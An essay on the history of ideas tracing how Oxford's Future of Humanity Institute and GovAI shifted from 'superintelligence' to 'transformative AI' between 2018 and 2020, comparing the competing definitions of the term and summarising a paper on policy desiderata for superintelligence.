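# From superintelligence to transformative AI in Oxford governance research, 2018–2020

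## The Oxford group and the question about its change of language

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and directed. Its members studied humanity's long-term prospects and the threats to them. From 2017 it housed GovAI, a team led by the political scientist Allan Dafoe that studied the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Bostrom had made the institute famous with a book about superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond the human one. Between 2018 and 2020 Dafoe's team wrote less about superintelligence and more about "transformative AI", a term that defines AI by the size of its effects on the world rather than by its capabilities. The team also wrote more about policies that governments and companies could work on at the time, and in a 2020 essay Dafoe explained how such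 research was supposed to lead to good decisions.

How one reads the papers depends on why the researchers changed their language. If they had come to doubt that machines would suddenly surpass people, the new term reflects a change of mind. If they mainly wanted officials to listen, they may have had the same concern as before and only renamed it.

### The institute and the governance team

FHI began as a three-year project with a handful of staff. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risks, meaning events that could drive humanity to extinction or permanently destroy its potential. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, recalls that the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became a separate book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). It was a bestseller, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. Donors gave FHI much more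 money afterwards, and just before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff.

Dafoe, a scholar of war, had worked at Yale on the causes of peace between states and on reputation and honour as motives for fighting. He joined FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program. Accounts date the group differently because its name changed. GovAI gives its founding year as 2018, when the programme became the Centre for the Governance of AI, and lists two predecessors, the Oxford programme of 2017 and a Yale research group of 2016. At the end of 2018 the centre had five full-time researchers and a wider circle of affiliates.

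Whatever its reasons for adopting a new vocabulary, Dafoe's team did so while working alongside Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, and not as a rival group. Creighton (2018), in *Governing AI*, describes the two men as co-directors of the programme, which had grown out of an earlier FHI centre on AI strategy.

In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe (2019) used "governance" descriptively for the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies and institutions as well as laws. In its normative sense, the word means a good set of such processes. AI governance research is the study of how humanity can best manage the transition to advanced AI. In the group's research agenda, *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) used "advanced AI" to mean systems substantially more capable than those of 2018, with no claim about how general their abilities are. He paired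 AI governance with AI safety, the technical study of how to build such systems so that they do no harm. In an example from the agenda, a leading laboratory concludes that one big push would give it superhuman abilities in fields such as persuasion or cyber-operations within 6 to 24 months. A safety researcher would ask how to build the system safely, while a governance researcher would ask who should decide on its release and what would keep rival firms and countries from cutting corners to get there first.

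### The older vocabulary

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition does not specify how to build one. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces one route, which predates FHI, to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

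Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It could last days or decades. A discontinuity is a sudden jump in capability well above the earlier trend. A fast takeoff doesn't require one, since progress can be very fast and still continuous if each step follows closely on the last. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to gain complete control over the rest of the world. A fast takeoff makes such a lead more likely, because rivals have less time to catch up. It also focuses attention on a single project and whether its machine does what its makers intended. In a slow takeoff, many governments and companies have years to respond, and ordinary policy has a larger role.

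Two further terms describe the moral outlook of many people in this circle. Effective altruism is a research field and a community whose members try to find and act on the best ways of doing good. It developed in Oxford around the philosophers Toby Ord, who worked at FHI, and William MacAskill. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Dafoe gave a version of the reasoning in a 2017 talk in Boston at EA Global, the effective altruists' conference. If a billion people lived sustainably for a billion years, there would be 10,000 trillion lives (10⁹ × 10⁹ person-years, divided by about 100 years per life, is 10¹⁶), so even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction would have a large expected value. Dafoe did not want the figures taken too seriously, but the argument explains why a scholar of international relations would focus on the rare and extreme problems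 of AI rather than the more common ones, just as he advised people who want to reduce deaths in war to study world wars before civil wars.

### When the language changed

The main dates run as follows.

- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2015–2016: FHI sets up its centre on AI strategy, in 2015 according to Creighton and in 2016 according to Sandberg. In 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), later FHI's largest funder, publishes a definition of transformative AI.
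- 2017: Dafoe launches the Governance of AI Program, speaks in Boston and, in July, completes a first draft of his research agenda.
- 2018: The group publishes reports on malicious uses of AI and on China's AI strategy. Version 1.0 of the agenda bears the date 27 August. The programme becomes a centre.
- 2019: Baobao Zhang and Dafoe publish a large study of American public opinion on AI.
- 2020: Dafoe publishes his essay on the impact of governance research. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising.
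- 2021: GovAI leaves the university and becomes an independent non-profit, in June according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* entry.

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. GovAI continues as an independent organisation under Ben Garfinkel, who was one of its researchers at Oxford.

The new term was in use before the agenda of August 2018, although on these dates the agenda looks like the moment of change. In the Boston talk Dafoe showed a graph of exponentially growing computing power and said that nobody knew when it would lead to transformative AI. He added that intelligence has more than one dimension, so machines could be superhuman in some domains long before others. Later he wondered what voting rules should govern an organisation that decides how to test and deploy superintelligence. When he reported a survey of AI researchers, he spoke of "human-level machine intelligence",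 which he defined as machines better than all humans at every task. He used all three expressions within half an hour or so, for different purposes. The organisers lightly edited the transcript, but they are unlikely to have added "transformative AI", which occurs twice in his argument about timing.

The July 2017 date on the agenda is weaker evidence. It shows that a draft existed, but not that the draft contained the definition Dafoe published thirteen months later. He certainly revised the text in between. Carrick Flynn, who managed FHI's AI strategy programme at the time, quoted a draft by Dafoe in a post of 27 September 2017, *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017). That draft divided the field into four clusters of research, and the published agenda has three. Flynn's own definition of the field in the post mentioned advanced AI systems and "especially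 transformative AI", so at least two people at the institute were using the term in 2017.

Others there kept closer to Bostrom's language. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher at FHI, wrote a career guide that Wiblin (2017) announced that June in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*. The guide explained long-term AI policy partly through the risks of "human-level or superintelligent AI", and added that such AI would have transformative consequences for society. Brundage was thus already using the adjective before it became the name of a category.

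Dafoe makes the substitution during an interview published on 18 May 2018, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Asked what he would tell people who think that superintelligence is far off or not very risky, he replies, "Let's forget about superintelligence," and proposes to talk instead about AI that could radically disrupt wealth, power or world order. He then argues that even the AI of the day, with more data and sensors but no better algorithms, could produce extreme risks. The interview was probably recorded about six months before it was published, since Dafoe mentions that he has just come from lunch after his talk at EA Global in London, and the last London conference before publication was in November 2017. The exchange is weak evidence that he had stopped believing in superintelligence, because he was answering a sceptic and may have set the premise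 aside only for the sake of argument.

From 2018 onwards, then, the group published the term and its use spread. The agenda gave it a definition that other researchers could cite. By January 2019 the group had made the term part of its public identity. GovAI's *About us* page described the centre's focus as the political challenges of transformative AI, and mentioned "more immediate policy issues" as a further part of its work.

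### Three changes that need separate dates

The group changed its vocabulary, took up new research subjects, and produced a new account of impact, meaning how research leads to better outcomes. These changes are easy to confuse, but a researcher can make any one of them without the others. For example, a paper on China's AI industry needs no special word for powerful future AI, and a researcher can replace "superintelligence" with "transformative AI" throughout a manuscript without changing anything else in it.

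The dates differ too. FHI held its workshop on malicious uses of AI in 2017, before the agenda came out. In his Boston talk that year, Dafoe already said that the near term was often the best place to act on long-term insights, partly because long-term problems often look like present ones "magnified a hundred-fold". But in August 2018, the month the agenda was published, the GovAI researcher Jade Leung told Creighton that the group had no sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term, given how uncertain the whole problem was. The fullest statement of how the research was meant to help came only in Dafoe's 2020 essay. An explanation that fits the choice of words in 2017 may therefore explain little about the essay.

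### Three explanations

The first explanation is that the researchers changed their beliefs about takeoff. Dafoe explicitly linked such beliefs to the choice of subjects in the agenda, noting that if AI improved suddenly across a broad range of tasks, much of his proposed work on the kinds and order of new capabilities would be unproductive. Someone who came to expect gradual progress would have good reason to study intermediate stages, and to want a word for AI that falls short of superintelligence but still upends economies or armies. If so, doubts about a sudden takeoff should appear before the new language or together with it. The wording should change for every audience at about the same time, and what the researchers told one another in private should match what they published. But Dafoe was already using the new term in the Boston talk in 2017, so a change of mind in 2019 cannot have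 led him to it, though it could have encouraged him and others to use it more.

If the group changed its language to gain credibility with policymakers and academics, we should see a different pattern. Its choice of words should depend more on the audience than on the year, with "transformative AI" or "advanced AI" for ministries and journals and "superintelligence" for colleagues and effective altruists. The shift should speed up as the group seeks out officials, and the older worries should persist in private. Dafoe did have a motive of this sort. Asked in Boston whether people in power understood the problem, he said that many in government were likely to dismiss worries about superintelligence. But he also reported that doctoral students at political science workshops had not found his talks on the subject crazy, and he used "transformative AI" that day with an audience that needed no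 persuading, which suggests at least that he did not reserve the term for outsiders.

The remaining possible explanation is pressure from funders. Open Philanthropy had defined transformative AI before the Oxford group took up the term, and it made large grants to FHI in 2017 and 2018. If funding caused the change, the group's wording should follow the funder's wording and the timing of its grants. The new wording should also be most common in documents a funder reads, such as proposals and annual reports, and researchers should admit privately to priorities they had played down. Agreement between funder and researchers would not by itself show pressure, because people who read the same work and attend the same conferences pick up each other's words. It is also unclear why Open Philanthropy would have wanted less talk of superintelligence, since Dafoe named it in 2017 among those who shared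 his view of AI as a risk to humanity's whole future.

All three explanations can be partly true, even of one person. A researcher might take a term from a funder's essay, find that civil servants respond well to it, and later come to think that it describes the likely course of AI better than the old term did. Different changes may also have had different causes. The funder may have supplied the word and civil servants may have given researchers a reason to keep using it, while beliefs about takeoff may have had more influence on which subjects seemed worth studying.

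## How transformative AI was defined

Between 2016 and 2019, people in and around the Oxford group worked with four main definitions of transformative AI. All four refer to AI's effects on the world, but they differ over how large those effects must be and whether AI must actually have them or only be capable of them. Depending on the definition, a paper about "transformative AI" may concern something close to superintelligence or a technology more like electricity.

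### Open Philanthropy's definition

The earliest definition came from Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) prepared readers for the foundation's decision to make the risks of AI a major priority. To consider where to give money, Karnofsky first asked how many people a problem affects and how deeply. In its work on US policy, the foundation had considered reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He wanted a larger comparison for AI, so he looked for the most significant developments in history and settled on the rise of farming and the industrial revolution. He roughly defined transformative AI as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

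Because that wording left much to judgment, he added a detailed definition. AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these tests:

- The science test: AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- The jobs test: AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
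- The AI technology test: surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology based on AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

The jobs test measures what machines can do, without referring to historical revolutions. Karnofsky thought such broad ability would probably transform the economy, but an observer could apply the test before that happened. The science test combines an ability with an eventual effect. His detailed definition is therefore only partly about effects, and he noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. Both definitions are capability-neutral in a limited sense, because AI can qualify without consciousness, emotions or many other human abilities.

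Karnofsky compared his term with Bostrom's superintelligence, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and high-level machine intelligence. AGI usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and high-level machine intelligence means AI that matches or beats an ordinary worker in most occupations. He expected that anything meeting one of these descriptions would probably pass the jobs test too, which would make superintelligence one kind of transformative AI. But AI could also be transformative by outperforming people in only a few important domains. His example was a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did.

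Karnofsky gave two reasons for wanting the wider term. First, systems narrower than superintelligence might bring different benefits and dangers that still deserved attention. Second, the wider term mattered to his forecast. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, partly because there were many routes to it, some of which didn't require machines to replicate most functions of the human brain. In the survey he found most useful, AI researchers' answers implied a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2024 (the median) or 2034 (the mean). He considered that mostly a more restrictive concept than transformative AI, and a broader category is at least as probable as a narrower one inside it, so he could count the answers in favour of his estimate.

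Karnofsky wanted a category that covered everything big enough to matter to a foundation. Neither of his reasons concerned how a word sounds to officials or depended on doubts about superintelligence.

### Dafoe's intermediate size

In his August 2018 agenda, Dafoe quotes Karnofsky's rough wording of this definition in a forecast that AI will probably bring a transition of that size this century unless something interrupts its development. He then gives his own definition of transformative AI as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power".

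Because Dafoe's definition uses the word "could", a system qualifies before it has changed anything. He states no threshold for "radical", but in the agenda's introduction he compares the size of the changes that AI might bring within a decade or two with "the nuclear revolution or even the industrial revolution". The nuclear revolution, meaning the change that atomic weapons made to war and diplomacy, seems to be the smaller of these benchmarks. Nuclear weapons changed the balance of power between states, while most people's work and incomes went on much as before. If AI had a comparable effect, it would satisfy Dafoe's definition, which requires a radical change in only one of the three areas, but it might not satisfy Karnofsky's.

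Dafoe explains his choice in footnote 12. He asks writers to be clear about the size of impact they mean, because people had used "transformative" for impacts ranging from "the mundane reorganization of industries" to changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which he calls "revolutionary impacts". He uses the word for something in between. He says every definition involves trade-offs. A wider concept lets the field "contribute to and benefit from the broader conversation" about AI, in which few people are concerned with revolutionary impacts, but it "may take our eyes off the most important impacts, diluting our efforts".

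The phrase about a broader conversation is the closest the agenda comes to giving a social reason for the new vocabulary. Dafoe doesn't say whose conversation he means, but on the same page he cites economists on growth, inequality and unemployment, and security scholars on the risk of nuclear war. A field confined to revolutionary impacts would have had much less use for their work. The words "benefit from" suggest that he wanted to learn from such people as well as be heard by them.

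In the preface, Dafoe addresses the agenda to scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who give priority to extreme stakes, "such as many in the Effective Altruism community". These readers were likely to prefer the higher threshold, and he was defending a lower one, which may be why he concedes the danger of dilution so readily.

He also argues in the footnote that the intermediate definition will help researchers notice developments that seem small at first. He writes that the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. This is a good argument for paying attention early but a weaker one for a definition that accepts smaller effects, because farming and steam power eventually had effects large enough to meet Karnofsky's definition. The word "could" in Dafoe's definition helps with cases like the steam engine, because it allows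 researchers to study a technology before anyone can tell how large its effects will be.

Dafoe gives a different reason in the main text. Nobody knew which capabilities would have the greatest impact, so it was useful to attend to a broad range of them. He offers two analogies in a footnote. About ten years passed between Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin and a demonstration that convinced a major funder, Rockefeller, that it was worth serious investment. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers built their aeroplane two years later. If even inventors misjudge what they are close to achieving, researchers who watch only for a machine with every human ability may miss the capability with the greatest impact.

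This argument from uncertainty would apply equally well to a researcher whom nobody outside the institute read. It doesn't require a belief in slow takeoff, though it does require some doubt that every important capability will arrive at once. Dafoe put the uncertainty in the main text and the broader conversation in a footnote, which may mean that he gave the uncertainty more weight, but writers use footnotes for many reasons.

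### Back to the industrial revolution

Five months later the group published a definition with a higher threshold. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported a survey of American attitudes in *Artificial Intelligence* and included a description of their centre, GovAI, which defines transformative AI as advanced AI whose long-term effects "may be as profound as the industrial revolution". The survey findings do not use this definition.

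Dafoe had put his name to two different thresholds within half a year. He probably hadn't changed his mind. An organisation's description of itself has to be short, and any reader would recognise a comparison to the industrial revolution. Still, the difference fits poorly with the idea that the group wanted to sound moderate to outsiders, because the survey report, meant for the press and the public, uses the revolutionary threshold, while the agenda, meant for committed readers, uses the intermediate one.

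However, the comparison to the industrial revolution may have sounded less dramatic than it was. In June 2019, Luke Muehlhauser (2019), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the foundation's definition misunderstood it. Readers heard "industrial revolution" and thought of new factories and new software. Muehlhauser put some of the blame on business and policy talk about a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change than the foundation had in mind.

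To correct them he printed a chart of six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history: life expectancy at birth, GDP per person, the share of people living above extreme poverty, energy available per person, war-making capacity, and the share of people living in democracies. The chart grew out of *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (Muehlhauser 2017), an earlier investigation published as a personal project. In that investigation's figures, world GDP per person (in 1990 international dollars) stayed between about 90 and 200 from ancient times until 1800, then rose to 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. Average life expectancy may have varied by about five years before industrialization, and has since risen by about 36 years. The Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars are barely noticeable beside that rise. Muehlhauser reckons that even a universal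 cure for cancer, which would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, would fall far short of transforming the world in this sense.

Some of the flatness before 1800 comes from how he drew the chart. He drew smooth lines for life expectancy and poverty to represent what historians broadly believe. The data on democracy begin in 1800, so he entered zero for every earlier year. The figures for energy and war cover only the leading regions of East and West, and he found no long-run data on happiness or social ties. None of this affects his main point, since the rise after 1800 is large on any of the measures.

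Open Philanthropy published the note to correct people who took "transformative AI" to mean something modest. If it had wanted to hide how much it expected from AI, this misunderstanding would have helped, and it would probably have left it uncorrected. But Open Philanthropy was the funder, so the note is not direct evidence of what Dafoe's team in Oxford wanted people to think.

### Levels of transformation

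By the end of 2019, "transformative" covered so many sizes of change that two researchers outside Oxford, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University and Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge, tried to sort them. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) lists the definitions by Karnofsky, Dafoe, and Zhang and Dafoe, together with one that the political scientist Michael Horowitz gave in 2018. Horowitz defines transformative AI by its capability, which can go beyond a narrow task but "falls short of achieving superintelligence". A writer who moved from superintelligence to transformative AI would therefore have changed the subject under Horowitz's definition, but only widened it under Karnofsky's or Dafoe's.

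Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose that all technological transformations involve "practically irreversible change". A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. Electricity meets this condition because removing it now would probably kill a catastrophic number of people. Nuclear weapons meet it too, because humanity can't unlearn how to build them. But the condition is easy to meet. One of their examples is the QWERTY keyboard, which has survived since the 1870s even though people now commonly consider its layout suboptimal. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore add two dimensions, how broadly a change affects different parts of life and how extreme it is.

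The first version of the paper, from November 2019, had two levels of transformative AI, and a later version has three. Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI could change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Electricity is a general purpose technology, meaning that it changes many sectors at once. A widespread rise in productivity would be a sign of this level. Radically transformative AI could alter the measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

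This scheme uses "radically transformative" for what Karnofsky called transformative, and "transformative" alone for changes on the scale of electricity. It also uses "radical" for the largest changes, whereas Dafoe had used it for his intermediate size. Anyone comparing papers from 2018 to 2021 has to check which scale an author used, because the same words may describe changes of very different sizes.

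Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone are also more open than Dafoe about the social advantages of the term. They write that many people think AI on the scale of the industrial revolution is centuries away or impossible, so the middle level offers "a more widely acceptable alternative" for discussing extreme effects with a broader community of scholars. They also expect clearer communication between researchers and policymakers. Supporters of the vocabulary were clearly willing to say that it could help them reach a wider audience, but this is weaker evidence about Oxford, where neither Gruetzemacher nor Whittlestone worked.

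### Four test cases

Applying the definitions to particular cases makes their differences easier to see. The verdicts below are judgments, since none of the authors worked through all four.

| Case | Karnofsky, 2016 | Dafoe, 2018 | Zhang and Dafoe, 2019 | Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates all of science | Yes, if a resulting technology drives a transition of industrial size | Yes | Yes | Radically transformative |
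| AI surveillance entrenches a dictatorship | Only if the effect is as large as the industrial revolution | Yes, as a change in power | Doubtful for a single country | Narrowly transformative, possibly more |
| Narrow AI in nuclear command causes a war | Perhaps on the rough definition, doubtful on the detailed one | Only if the AI counts as advanced | Only if the AI counts as advanced | Narrowly transformative or more, depending on the war |
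| The AI of late 2026 | Not yet | Yes | Probably | Transformative, judged by its potential |

AI that automated science could be transformative without being a superintelligence, because it could develop one technology after another without being good at politics or conversation. Under Karnofsky's science test, the resulting technology must eventually become "widely credited" with the transition, so whether the AI counts as transformative depends, oddly, on what people later believe about its products.

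Whether AI surveillance counts as transformative depends partly on the scale of the regime it supports. Dafoe lists "robust totalitarianism" first among four sources of catastrophic risk, and explains that AI could support it through lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere. A single dictatorship that nobody could overthrow would meet his definition because it would be a radical change in power. Karnofsky mentions surveillance as a possible example of transformative AI but adds that it would depend on the details. Muehlhauser thought that authoritarian rule over the whole world could change the curves of human welfare enough to qualify, even without killing a billion people. A single police state would not change them enough. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone classify surveillance as narrowly transformative, but concede that it could rank higher if it led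 to robust authoritarianism.

An accidental nuclear war is the hardest case to classify. Suppose a program of modest ability sorts radar signals for a nuclear power and mistakes a harmless object for a missile, and officers launch a strike on its advice. Because the effect is enormous, the program may qualify under Karnofsky's rough definition, if a catastrophe can be a "transition" at all. Muehlhauser allowed for negative transformations and tried to guess how bad they would have to be. By his estimate, the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population without changing the long-run trend. The First World War and the influenza of 1918 together killed about 4.1%. He multiplied that second figure by four and rounded it down to 15%, or about 1.1 billion people, as the point at which he would seriously worry, and called the choice somewhat arbitrary. But a faulty classifier hardly meets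 Karnofsky's detailed definition, which requires a technology "sufficiently advanced" to drive the change.

Dafoe's definition has a similar gap. It covers only advanced AI, so it excludes a program no better than those of 2018, however much damage the program does. It leaves open which abilities a system has but requires it to be better than the systems of the time, so it is less capability-neutral than it looks. His agenda nonetheless includes inadvertent nuclear war among the catastrophic risks, because advanced AI could make a crisis escalate faster than people can manage. Only Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition, which covers "any AI technology or application", clearly includes the faulty classifier.

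The best AI systems of late 2026 can prove famous theorems, but their effects on the economy are still modest. A definition of transformative AI that requires only that a system "could" cause major change therefore includes them more readily than one that requires the change to occur.

Karnofsky's definition excludes these systems for now, because they have not caused a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and most of the world's jobs involve work that they can't do alone. His 2016 forecast remains open until 2036. Dafoe's definition already includes them, because they are far more capable than anything in 2018 and could plainly lead to radical changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also count potential effects, and they had named larger language models as a plausible route to their middle level. People who agree on the facts about AI in 2026 can therefore disagree about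 whether transformative AI exists, depending on which definition they use.

### Hindsight, circularity and warning

That disagreement points to the most common complaint about such definitions, which is that people can apply them only afterwards. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who reviewed 101 definitions of advanced AI, notes in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023) that people may be able to call AI transformative only once it has spread through the economy, and that this makes the term a poor basis for regulation. A regulator needs to know whether a law covers a system before a company releases it, ideally before the company builds it.

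The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), arguing that AI's effect on the economy is a property of the world, not of an AI system. For instance, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, so testing the system alone in a laboratory can't settle the question. They expect AI to take decades to spread, as electricity and computers did, and conclude that definitions based on impact give no way to anticipate that impact.

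Definitions of AI differ partly because people write them for different purposes. Maas distinguishes between defining AI to build it, to study its effects on society, and to regulate it, and he thinks definitions by effect suit the study of society particularly well. Dafoe was choosing research questions, so he only had to decide which possible effects deserved attention, not whether a given system was transformative. Definitions by capability can also be hard to use in law. In the 1990s, American export controls covered computers above a fixed speed, at first 195 million theoretical operations per second. Maas recounts that officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade as ordinary computers caught up.

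Another option is to define transformative AI by its potential, because nobody can say for certain beforehand which systems will change society. Dafoe did this by using the word "could", and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone did it deliberately. But such a definition is vague, because almost any powerful technology could lead to radical changes under some circumstances, and the definition doesn't help anyone judge which possibilities to take seriously.

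Another problem is that the definition can be circular. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone ask what would count as "radical" changes in Dafoe's sense. If the only answer is "changes big enough to transform society", the definition amounts to saying that transformative AI is AI that transforms things. Transformative AI is then important by definition, which a careless reader may mistake for a discovery. The claim that people will build such AI, and soon, is empirical and needs evidence. A comparison with history removes most of the circularity, because one can measure what happened after 1800, as Muehlhauser did. Karnofsky's jobs test removes all of it, because it refers to the jobs and wages of 2016. Dafoe's definition is the most vulnerable of the four to this problem, and his mention of the nuclear revolution is at best a rough guide to what counts as radical.

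A more serious problem for people who want to prevent a disaster is that a definition by effects gives no warning. By 2020 many forecasters had adopted a version by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever that was profitable. An economy that normally grows by 3% a year would then grow by 30% and double in under three years instead of about 23. Cotra's condition about profitable use separates what the software can do from how quickly firms adopt it, which answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. But Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, objected that AI might take control before economic growth speeds up, in which case someone waiting for the growth figures would learn that AI was transformative too late to act.

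The best reply to the problem of hindsight is that a definition doesn't have to give advance warning. Researchers can use effects to decide what matters while monitoring capabilities, and Dafoe's agenda proposes a good deal of work on measuring and forecasting capabilities. Later work made a similar division. An Open Philanthropy report on takeoff speeds defined AGI as AI that "could readily perform" all cognitive tasks, which researchers can in principle check before the economy changes. Broader discussions of strategy continued to use definitions based on effects. *Components of strategic clarity* (Maas, 2022) defined transformative AI by extreme and practically irreversible effects on society's long-term course, including disruption on the scale of the industrial revolution or a risk to humanity's existence. *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* gives a shorter definition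 based on irreversible changes broad enough to affect all of society. Irreversibility captures why these authors worry, but it makes the problem of hindsight worse, because it may take a long time to find out whether a change is permanent.

### Definitions and motives

All of these definitions except Horowitz's are broad enough to include superintelligence. Dafoe writes in the agenda that superintelligence would enable changes more profound than the agricultural or industrial revolution, which puts it well above his threshold for transformative AI. A researcher could therefore adopt the new term without giving up any belief about superintelligence or takeoff speed. Dafoe's argument from uncertainty is more informative about his beliefs, because it makes sense only for someone who doubts that every capability will arrive at once. It is good evidence that he was unsure in August 2018, but not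 that he had been sure before.

Footnote 12 gives some support to the credibility explanation, since Dafoe considered how the choice of concept would affect the field's relations with other people. But he wrote about joining a conversation, not avoiding an embarrassing word, and "superintelligence" appears on the next page, in the same section. The definitions give little support to the explanation that funders applied pressure. Dafoe borrowed the term from Open Philanthropy's circle and thanked Karnofsky and Muehlhauser in the agenda, but he set a lower threshold than theirs. Someone who wanted only to match a funder's language would have copied the definition along with the word. Determining whether the foundation's grants mattered in other ways would require the financial records.

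Footnote 12 and the argument from uncertainty explain the scope Dafoe gave the term "transformative AI" in 2018, but not why he was already using it in Boston in 2017.

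## How much superintelligence remained in the Oxford papers

A definition can leave room for superintelligence even if nobody still writes about it. Two texts from 2018 that share an author are a good test of whether researchers did. One is Dafoe's research agenda, and the other is *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), a philosophical paper about what good policy would look like if superintelligence were on its way.

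The first version of the paper is from 2016, version 4.3 is from 2018, and Oxford University Press published it in 2020 in a volume on the ethics of AI. The paper shows what Dafoe was willing to put his name to in 2018, but the project began at least two years earlier, so the 2020 volume is poor evidence of what the group was thinking in 2020.

### Policy on the assumption of superintelligence

Bostrom and colleagues assume that superintelligence arrives this century and ask what would follow, but they write that they "will not argue that this is a plausible or probable development". A reader who rejects the assumption can treat the paper as an intellectual exercise. Bostrom and colleagues do have a view of the odds, though, and in a footnote they cite surveys in which most machine-learning researchers thought human-level machine intelligence more likely than not by 2050 or 2060, and gave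 superintelligence a 75% chance of following within 30 years.

The assumption is large. In the assumed scenario, cheap machines can do almost all human work, including scientific research. Early versions may quickly build better ones, and economic growth speeds up, plausibly by several orders of magnitude. The conditional method avoids a dispute about forecasts, but the resulting policies are only as relevant as the scenario.

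They also avoid choosing a political philosophy, by borrowing the idea of a vector field from physics. A vector field assigns an arrow to every point in space, as a wind map does. Here the points are political positions, and each arrow is the policy change that someone in that position should accept if superintelligence is coming. Suppose a person thinks that states should now give economic equality an emphasis of X, and let Y stand for the special circumstances of superintelligence. The aim is to find a function f such that the person should give equality the emphasis f<sub>Y</sub>(X) in those circumstances. A socialist and a libertarian start from different values of X, but f might add the same amount to both. The idea of equality itself might also change, if some kinds of inequality stop mattering and others matter more.

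This works only if f is fairly simple. If every ideology needed a separate answer, f would be a lookup table and the method would achieve nothing. The paper also excludes changes that nobody would want as a general rule. For example, superintelligence might give each of two rivals a stronger reason to attack the other. The change is the same for both, but neither would want a rule that told both to attack more.

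The results are "desiderata", or qualities that a good policy should have, in four groups:

- **Efficiency:** speedy progress towards safe superintelligence and its benefits; good safety techniques; a means of stabilising the world if a failure of global coordination would otherwise be catastrophic; and little chaos along the way.
- **Allocation:** some benefit for everyone, generosity where it costs almost nothing, and reasonable continuity in who holds wealth and power.
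- **Population:** no mistreatment of sentient digital minds, and a coordinated policy on creating new beings.
- **Process:** wise and technically competent decision-makers, the capacity to act fast, and rules that can adapt.

### The argument about allocation

The allocation group rests on four special circumstances. The first is that superintelligence would put everyone at risk. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If somebody builds a dangerous machine, she bears her share of the risk without having agreed to it, so fairness requires that she also share in the gains if all goes well. They extend this principle to other technologies, arguing that policymakers should consider compensating people for risks others impose on them, especially where nobody could compensate them after the harm, for instance because they would be dead.

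Superintelligence could also reshuffle wealth and power. The paper distinguishes concentration, in which fewer people hold more, from permutation, in which the ranking changes and the rich may become poor. Machines that replace workers would shift income from wages to capital, which fewer people own. The first project to succeed might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Rapid change would reward lucky investors and ruin others, and automated surveillance would let a regime survive without wide support. The paper doesn't predict these outcomes, but claims that extreme reshuffling is more likely with superintelligence than without it. People who dislike such reshuffling, or expect to lose by it, therefore have a stronger reason to want continuity.

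The third circumstance is ignorance. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose the rules of their society as if from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they will have in it. People today are in something like this position, since nobody knows who will build superintelligence, or where. Extra money matters less to people the more they have, so most would gain from agreeing in advance to share the wealth from superintelligence, just as they gain from insurance. The same goes for power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, although the expected number of lives is one in both cases.

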